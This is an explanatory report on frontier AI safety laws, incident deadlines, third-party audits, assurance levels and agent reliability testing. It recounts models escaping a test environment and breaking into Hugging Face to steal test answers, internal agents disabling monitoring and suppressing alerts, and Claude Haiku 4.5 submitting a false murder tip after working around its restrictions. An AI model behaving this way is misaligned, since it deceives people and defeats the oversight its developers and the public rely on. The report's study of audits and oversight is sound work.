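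The incident deadlines differ in both length and starting point. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident, a term the law does not define, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out. Illinois gives them 72 hours from when they learn facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

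Suppose an engineer finds good evidence on 1 March that someone stole a model's weights and that the theft led to an injury. The company confirms this on 20 March. The Illinois report is due on 4 March. The California report is due on 4 April if "discovering" an incident means confirming it. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

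### Checking one threshold

OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit, without human intervention, previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. At that level OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

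On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for an upcoming model, Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, it had decided that Astra met the threshold, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). An auditor checking the promise to halt would need three kinds of evidence.

| Question | Evidence | Promise kept | Promise broken |
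|---|---|---|---|
| When did Astra reach the threshold? | Dated test results, working exploits, records of human help | OpenAI's date fits the results | Earlier results already met the definition |
| When did OpenAI have a Critical standard? | The approved text and its date | It came before development resumed | It came later, or is too vague to test |
| Did development stop in between? | Records of every Astra training run | No runs | Any run |

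The threshold is the hardest of these to define precisely. OpenAI reported that Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also reported that Astra combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, so OpenAI seems to have read its own definition cautiously.

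OpenAI may have been less cautious in July. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), several experts said the attack appeared to meet the Critical definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed but conceded that "all severity levels" might require deeper control of a computer than the models had shown. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical. An auditor should ask why the July models did not qualify under the second condition. The answer probably depends on whether Hugging Face counts as a hardened target.

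Whether OpenAI halted development is a simpler question. The company paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the July attack. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August. If the smaller-scale work included developing Astra after 6 August and before a Critical standard existed, OpenAI broke its promise, assuming that "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger that promise. *Path to Astra* gives no date for adopting such a standard, but a few dated documents would settle most of this.

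### Compliance since January 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February, a month after the law took effect. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI was treating as High for cybersecurity, without the safeguards its framework requires against a model that deceives or sabotages its developer. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, and that this one could not. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy.

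The Midas Project has the better reading of the text. The framework mentions long-range autonomy where it explains why a High model is dangerous, but the adjacent list of safeguards requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use without making long-range autonomy a condition. In OpenAI's favour, its report on the model, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

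Developers have also changed the frameworks themselves. In February Anthropic replaced its policy with one that no longer unconditionally commits it to pause training if its safeguards fall behind its models. OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). SB 53 allows such changes, even if they weaken the framework, provided the developer publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

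The Hugging Face attack led to the first major official action. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law, and cited reports that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). California sued on 16 November under its general unfair competition law and for public nuisance (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). The state alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack over two and a half days, and that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

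California's biggest case against a frontier developer relies on older laws, which reflects poorly on SB 53, but the statute's wording provides a reason. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so most of the 80 cases may not have needed a report. Another incident cited by Attorney General Rob Bonta comes closer to requiring one. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, but only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

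Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI reported any of this to the state. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, as CalMatters (2025) explained before the law took effect, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

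The site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic also stopped the automated process and added a check for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

None of the laws would have required a report. California's was the only one of the three state laws in force, and it applies only if Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, took more than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic does not publish how many it took. Even if the law applies, the incident was not reportable, because nobody stole the model's weights, died or was hurt, and the model deceived a police website rather than its developer. The New York and Illinois laws are similar enough that the answer would probably be the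 same. New York's original bill counted a model acting without a user's request as a safety incident, but only if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The EU requires a report of serious harm to health, property, infrastructure or the environment, or of a breach of fundamental-rights law, and the tip, which ended up in a spam folder, caused neither.

If the incident had qualified, Anthropic's notification nine days after discovery would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed a 72-hour deadline by six days. But the tip had already gone unnoticed for 72 days. No reporting deadline would shorten that earlier delay, because the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. To shorten it, a law would have to require developers to monitor what their models do on live websites.

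Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the incidents it disclosed minimal, and an agency that had to read about every misdirected web form would take longer to reach the serious cases. Yet a more capable model could do great damage if its actions went unnoticed for ten weeks. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced most of the incidents to the same habit of working around a restriction instead of stopping, and a regulator would want to know about that pattern. Large developers already send California summaries of internal risk, and it would take little extra work to include a count of minor incidents and the time each took to detect.

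### Who should write the standard

Johnston objects that SB 53 lets a company adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", change it at will and get into trouble only for violating it or lying about it. If a developer promises only to "take appropriate steps", rather than to halt development at a defined level of hacking ability, it is almost impossible to show that it broke the promise. A law that enforces companies' own promises therefore gives them a reason to make those promises vague. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows how much ambiguous wording can protect a developer.

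Still, a company's own rules can constrain it. OpenAI's threshold was specific enough for outsiders to accuse the company in July, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It also had other reasons to do so after the Hugging Face attack, so the framework's effect is hard to isolate. Lawmakers could keep the flexibility and remove much of the incentive to be vague by requiring companies to state, for each threshold, the test that would show a model has crossed it and the action that follows.

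Industry opponents of mandatory audits object that lawmakers have not defined what an audit measures. Financial auditors check accounts against rules that a separate body maintains. Levi and colleagues report that Illinois tells its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no generally accepted standard exists for deciding whether a model is Critical. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether Astra's browser and operating-system exploits cover "many" systems. The objection is much weaker for the other duties. An auditor can check whether a developer published its framework, issued a report with the model and met a 72-hour deadline, and can report on these separately from the judgement about capability.

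Defenders of flexible laws reply that fixed technical rules would soon be obsolete. The testing of Astra supports their argument. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model's training data had included the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. A statute with a pass mark on the old test would already need amending. That is a good reason to keep test scores out of statutes, but a statute can refer to the latest version of a technical standard, which technical bodies can revise far more often than legislatures revise laws. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly takes a similar approach, treating developers as compliant with one of its duties if they agree to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements.

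OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but now wants the law to go further. In August it asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This monitoring would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, and would come closer to addressing the Philadelphia problem than any reporting deadline. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, says that the cost could shield OpenAI from smaller rivals, but that the protections may also be necessary. Limiting the duty to SB 53's large developers would address much of that concern, though it would miss well-funded laboratories with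 few sales.

On 18 November, California's government recommended legislation with safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. If the legislature agrees, auditors there would have a standard that the developers did not write.

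## Carrying out a safety audit

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model's hacking ability before its staff use the model extensively. An expert who measures that ability in one of the models is carrying out an evaluation. A red team plays the attacker and looks for weaknesses in a model or in the developer's defences. For example, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

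Evaluations and red-teaming alone don't show whether a developer kept its safety promise. The developer's compliance department could check that in an internal review, but the public would have to trust the department's findings. An auditor is an outsider who checks whether the developer kept the promise for every model it covers, using records the public can't see. The auditor may run evaluations or hire a red team to gather evidence for a conclusion about the company.

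In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how safety audits could work. They want auditors to have "deep, secure access to non-public information". Some of the contributors work for organisations, including METR, that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in audits being adopted.

### What Illinois requires

Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. This requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best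 practices. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but no payment may depend on the audit's result.

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. The developer may impose security rules to protect its trade secrets, confidential business information and cybersecurity, as well as national security and public safety. For instance, it may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and bind the auditor to confidentiality.

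The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the requirements;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and the reasons for it, and recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge of compliance and given them the power to enforce it;
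- a list of the people who worked on the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
- the methods the auditor used and the kind of information it reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must keep the full text for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. As with a transparency report, it may redact trade secrets, security details and anything other laws require it to withhold, if it explains the redactions.

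The state therefore doesn't routinely see more of the report than the public does. Even when officials ask for it, the Act lets the developer give them a redacted version. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy officials hold from public records requests, so the legislature evidently expected them to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation.

The Act does not define "substantially complied". Suppose a developer released six models and published five transparency reports on time and the sixth two days late. Most auditors would probably call that substantial compliance. If the developer instead skipped the risk assessment for its most capable model, good assessments of the other five should not be enough. The auditor has to weigh how much risk each failure created. The list of material deviations at least gives readers grounds to disagree with the verdict.

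The auditor checks compliance only with Section 10, which contains the rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and false statements. The 72-hour deadline for incident reports is in Section 15, so the auditor need not check it unless the developer has committed to it in its own framework. The Act is stricter about any federal rules that developers could follow instead, which must require independent audits of incident reporting as well as of risk assessments. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out that California and New York also let federal rules replace some of their own, but without requiring audits.

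New York's RAISE Act originally contained a similar audit duty. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), negotiators quietly removed it after months of talks that industry heavily influenced. The center doesn't identify the argument that persuaded them. In Illinois, trade groups such as NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress argued that an audit duty was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or accepted safety standards. The center replies that the 2028 start leaves time to develop these, and that the duty will create demand for them.

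Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Illinois bill. The Korea Times (2026) noted that regulated companies rarely side with the legislators regulating them. Concessions from lawmakers made their support easier to win. According to the radio station Rewind 93.5, later amendments moved the start from 2027 to 2028 and, partly in response to Anthropic's concerns, clarified who may audit, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information.

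### One audit from start to finish

The auditor and the developer first agree on the audit's scope in a contract. To check the developer's promise about hacking tests, the auditor needs a list of every model the developer trained that year, including those it never released.

A full audit would cover much more than hacking. Brundage and colleagues recommend four categories of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and fraud;
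- unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent permanently deleting important files;
- failures of information security, such as the theft of model weights;
- harm that arises from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

When the categories were compared with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, the only incidents that did not fit involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did no great harm. The fourth category goes beyond the American state laws. Biased outputs count as unintended behaviour only if they are serious enough to risk large-scale harm. The scheme excludes slow changes to society, such as the loss of skills.

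Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can give a misleading picture of the developer. An auditor might study the public chatbot while staff use a more powerful model with fewer restrictions. The company might relax a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat might still complete a harmful task when other software splits it into innocent-looking steps. The public service's defenses also offer little protection if the company stores the model's weights carelessly.

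The next step is to arrange access. Each kind answers different questions.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | The model's answers to the auditor's prompts | Abilities and failures that appear in answers | Abilities the model does not show when asked; other models |
| Part of the internals ("gray-box") | Written reasoning, the probabilities of possible next words, some internal activity | Signs that the model is holding back or recognises a test | Causes that lie elsewhere in the network |
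| All of the internals ("white-box") | Weights, architecture and all internal activity | How the model produces an answer, as far as researchers can interpret it | How the company trained and uses the model |
| Training records | Data, logs and use of computing | Undisclosed training runs; test answers in the training data; dates | Anything the company never recorded |
| Staff interviews | Accounts of how people made decisions | Gaps between policy and practice; pressure to approve a release | What staff do not know or will not say |

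An auditor who can only query a model may underestimate what it can do, because the model refuses dangerous requests that it could carry out. Auditors therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. A few dated log entries would also show when the developer tested its models, which an auditor could not learn even from unlimited queries.

The auditor then collects evidence by comparing the date of each model's hacking test with the date staff began using that model extensively. If the developer broke its promise for one of the twelve models and the auditor checked only four at random, the chance of missing the violation would be 8/12, or 67%. Here the auditor can easily check all twelve, but an audit that covers thousands of decisions has to rely on samples.

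If the records show that staff began using the ninth model on 3 May but the test ended on 9 May, the auditor interviews the people who approved the early use. They may say that it was a small trial, or that a manager wanted the model in use before a deadline. Companies are less likely to write down the second kind of reason, so interviews are worth doing even when the documents look complete.

The auditor also repeats some of the developer's tests and adds others that the developer hasn't seen. If the developer reported that the ninth model failed 45 of 50 hacking tasks, the auditor can rerun a sample to see whether the developer tested as it described or picked a favourable result. The auditor must also confirm that it is testing the right model. Brundage and colleagues report that companies sometimes switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are overloaded, or update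 a model halfway through an evaluation.

Before finishing the report, the auditor shows the developer a draft. The developer should be able to correct factual errors, supply missing context and respond to the conclusions, and the auditor should record the developer's objections. In the example, the developer might object that only 40 people used the ninth model before 9 May, so the use wasn't extensive. The auditor would check the usage logs. If those 40 people had the model write most of the company's code that week, the auditor should keep the finding. The Illinois Act doesn't explicitly include this step, but the auditor must give the reasons for each deviation and will normally have to ask the company for them.

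In this case, the auditor would conclude that the developer kept its promise for eleven models and broke it for one. The auditor would also state how confident it is and what it could not examine, and might recommend that the developer's software block staff access until someone has recorded a test result.

The last step is publication. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary that the auditor has stated is fair. Someone also has to judge the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and assessed the scope of the redactions, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the redactions were material. In Illinois, the developer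 redacts the audit report after the auditor has finished, so the first independent check of those redactions could come a year later, in the next audit.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much to trust a conclusion.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it could conclude |
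|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; selected documents; some interviews | Most of what the company states about itself | "We found no evidence that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack." |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some internals of the main systems; samples of training logs and data; computing and decision records; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | "The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rule for this model." |
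| 3. High | Several years | Every model in full; all training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | "The company carried out no undisclosed training run above the agreed size." |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | That nobody has a way to cheat that the designers of the checks had never thought of | "The company complied, even allowing for attempts to evade the checks." |

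*The conclusions are paraphrases of the proposal's examples.*

The biggest step is from level 2 to level 3. A level 2 auditor can catch carelessness and selective reporting but would probably miss a well-planned fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily.

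These two levels are not yet feasible, first of all because the auditor would have to show that the company had hidden nothing important. One method is to compare the computing a company could have done with the computing it has recorded. A developer that owns 100,000 H100 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. At the 50% utilisation used earlier, each chip-hour provides about 1.78 × 10^18 operations. If the records explain 97% of the chip-hours, the other 3% would allow

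0.03 × (8.76 × 10^8) × (1.78 × 10^18) ≈ 4.7 × 10^25 operations.

That is more than it took to train the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples. To rule out a secret run of 10^26 operations, the auditor would have to account for about 94% of the chip-hours and know that the company wasn't renting chips elsewhere. Even perfect accounts of large training runs would leave smaller dangers, because an engineer can switch off a safety filter with almost no computing, and a thief can carry the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

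Secrecy makes a safety audit harder, because the weights and security records an auditor most needs are also what a thief would most want. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could in principle let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else about it, but they still take too much computation for large models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that hides the model from the tester and the test from the company, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

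Conclusions at these levels must also hold between inspections, but nobody has built monitoring that reliably detects every important change without exposing secrets. Eventually, the auditor will have to detect deception by the AI systems themselves.

The Illinois Act sets no assurance level. It gives auditors a right to all reasonably necessary materials, which could support a level 2 audit. But an auditor could also produce a report with all seven required elements after just reading the documents and interviewing a few managers. Readers will have to work out the level from the auditor's description of its methods.

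### Outside reviews by METR

METR has carried out some of the best-documented outside reviews of frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues count its review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 among the first level 1 audits. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed METR redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation.

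A review from spring 2026 shows more clearly what an outsider can find. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The report focused on AI research, where automation could speed up AI progress dangerously. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

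METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a process that began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public document with the survey questions, an internal review and some results of its monitoring for faster AI research. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and the finished review on 27 April.

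METR found serious weaknesses in the survey. The lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the results would have looked just as reassuring. Five employees had first chosen another answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although a model that did all the work of research under human direction could speed up AI progress enormously.

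METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees, and it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the non-public evidence out of its report.

METR expected Anthropic to correct its report by stating that an employee had not answered directly and by describing the assumed improvements as "modest". It published one review of the original report and another that assumed these changes, so readers can see which criticisms the company dealt with. The weaknesses in the survey itself remained. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. It relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research.

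Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. Still, if companies can block reviews, the published ones may be less critical than the blocked ones. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR disclose throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. METR wants future agreements to give companies control only over redactions.

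METR also carried out a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026 that came closer to an audit of whole companies. METR tested whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside the company that built them. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence about how the companies control agents. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one that, according to its law firm Neal & Leroy, runs to more than 300 pages. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts on Backlist.

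The deeper access allowed METR (2026) to state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. But in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR expected "rogue deployments", meaning agents that operate without the company's permission, to become substantially more robust within months. Even a well-supported conclusion of this kind therefore holds only for a short time.

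Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outside testing can make a model safer, although the institutes did not audit the companies themselves.

### Leaks, paperwork and lawsuits

Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Every person with access to weights or security plans is another target for spies, and an auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another. Companies in other industries manage similar risks before a merger, often by letting a separate team study confidential data in an isolated environment. Auditors can likewise run tests on the developer's computers without taking a copy of the weights, and can divide sensitive material among themselves so that nobody sees all of it.

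These precautions can weaken an audit, because an auditor who may not copy documents or take notes will struggle to justify its findings later or let anyone else check them. The Illinois Act permits such restrictions but also requires access to whatever the auditor reasonably needs. A sensible compromise would be to let auditors keep full notes in a secure room at the company, where a second auditor could consult them.

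Critics also fear that auditors will check paperwork rather than safety, since a developer with a vague framework can easily pass. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights still considers the Illinois audit worthwhile because experts have not agreed on how to measure safety. However, the center wants other states to set minimum standards for frameworks.

The required assessment of internal controls offers some protection, because an auditor could find every document in order and still report that nobody at the company had the authority to stop a release. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors compare the company with best practice in its industry. This comparison would expose a weak framework, but it would also give auditors more discretion and companies more to dispute.

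False reassurance is harder to prevent. Auditors approved the accounts of Enron and Wirecard before both companies collapsed in accounting scandals, and much of the public still believes that a clean audit rules out fraud. People could misread AI audits in the same way. A headline saying METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low would be accurate, but it would omit METR's finding that Anthropic had not proved it. Auditors can reduce the danger by stating the assurance level, and what they took on trust, next to the conclusion. Even a level 1 audit is usually better than the company's word alone, as long as people don't mistake it for a level 3 audit.

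The law firm Cooley warns that an audit report could guide regulators' investigations and serve as evidence in lawsuits, because it describes unresolved risks and gaps between policy and practice. Regulators want audits partly because they reveal such problems. Private citizens cannot sue under the Illinois Act, but plaintiffs could cite a published report in a case under another law. A company that fears this may write less down or press the auditor for milder wording, either of which would make the audit less useful. But a favourable report could help a careful developer defend itself after an accident.

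Cooley advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court. Privilege is unlikely to protect the official report, since the developer must publish it and the Act doesn't list privilege among the grounds for redaction. A company could have its lawyers commission a confidential rehearsal before the official audit. If it then fixed any problems the rehearsal found, its models would be safer, but the public might never learn about them.

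## Testing whether a model behaves predictably

An auditor's test results are only useful if the model later behaves similarly for users. Predictability can mean that the developer can forecast a model's abilities before training ends, that the model responds similarly when people repeat or slightly reword a request, or that people can foresee its failures in use. A model can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a booking agent that refunds the wrong customer every time is consistent, but the failure will still surprise a developer that never tested refunds.

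| Question | What the auditor collects | What the auditor measures |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer forecast abilities? | Dated forecasts with ranges, written before training ended; later test results | How often the results fall within the ranges |
| Does the model behave alike across runs and wordings? | Several runs and several rewordings of each task | How much success varies |
| Can people foresee its failures? | The model's stated confidence; large samples of realistic use; incidents after release | Whether confidence matches success; an upper bound on the failure rate; how many incidents the tests had anticipated |

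### Forecasting abilities before training ends

Developers forecast by training a series of small models in the same way as the planned large one. They measure each small model's average error in predicting the next token, which usually falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows:

error = E + a / C^b.

Here C is the training compute, E is the error that no amount of training would remove, and a and b are constants the developer fits to the small models. If b is 0.07, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 15% of the avoidable error. Increasing compute from 10^22 operations to the 3.6 × 10^25 used for the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples would remove about 44% of it. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes an accurate forecast of this kind, made from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

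Individual abilities are harder to forecast because the average covers an enormous number of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with, say, hacking. Many dangerous tasks also need a long chain of correct steps. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. A small model can therefore look incapable of a task that a larger one does easily. Even a forecast of 97% per step, give or take two points, implies a success rate anywhere from 36% to 82% on the whole task.

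Trends across released models can mislead in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. The doubling has sped up, and recent models exceeded AISI's earlier trends. AISI also found that letting agents use more computing power during a test changes both their measured ability and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. A forecast therefore has to state how much computing power the later test will allow.

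An auditor can score a developer's forecasts, including the risk-tier forecasts that the EU's Code of Practice requires. If a developer predicts a range for each of ten abilities and is 80% confident in each range, about eight of the results should fall inside their ranges. The auditor should also report how wide the ranges are, because a range of 0% to 100% would always contain the result.

### Repeated runs and small changes of wording

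Two agents can both succeed 80% of the time and differ greatly in reliability. One might always solve the same eight tasks out of ten and always fail the other two, so its user learns which jobs to keep away from it. The other might solve every task in four runs out of five, so its user never knows when it will fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate the two with a consistency score. If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, then

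consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks.

The first agent scores 1 and the second scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the score is meaningful only alongside the success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking. Each model attempted every task five times, and then again with five rewordings of the instructions. The researchers also made the models' tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of the data the tools returned, and asked each model how confident it was in its work. They used the results to calculate twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Predictability here means only how well a model's stated confidence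 indicates when it is likely to fail.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, although the models became much more accurate. The gains were moderate on the customer-service tasks and barely noticeable on the research tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents handled broken tools well, but rewording the instructions still caused problems for many of them. An auditor who tests only one wording could easily overrate such an agent.

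Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that when they claimed to be 80% sure, they were right closer to 80% of the time. But on the research tasks, they were not noticeably better at reporting higher confidence when they succeeded than when they failed, and some of the latest models were worse. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

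Five runs per task can be too few to reveal inconsistency. A model that succeeds 90% of the time on every task will still get five out of five on 59% of them and look fully consistent there. The study also used only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety violations. An auditor would also have to check the answer key. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. After Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, most models looked better calibrated, because a model that confidently gives the right answer seems overconfident when the key is wrong.

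### How many clean trials are enough

The failures that matter most to a safety audit may be too rare to appear in five runs or even five thousand. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

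| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but after 3,000 trials without a failure, the auditor can't rule out a model that fails 10,000 times a day. One failure in those trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

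Running three million trials is practical for short questions that a program can grade, but not for long tasks. In the hacking exercises that Anthropic investigated in September 2026, each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work. At ten hours each, three million runs would take about 3,400 years, or four months with 10,000 copies of the model working at once.

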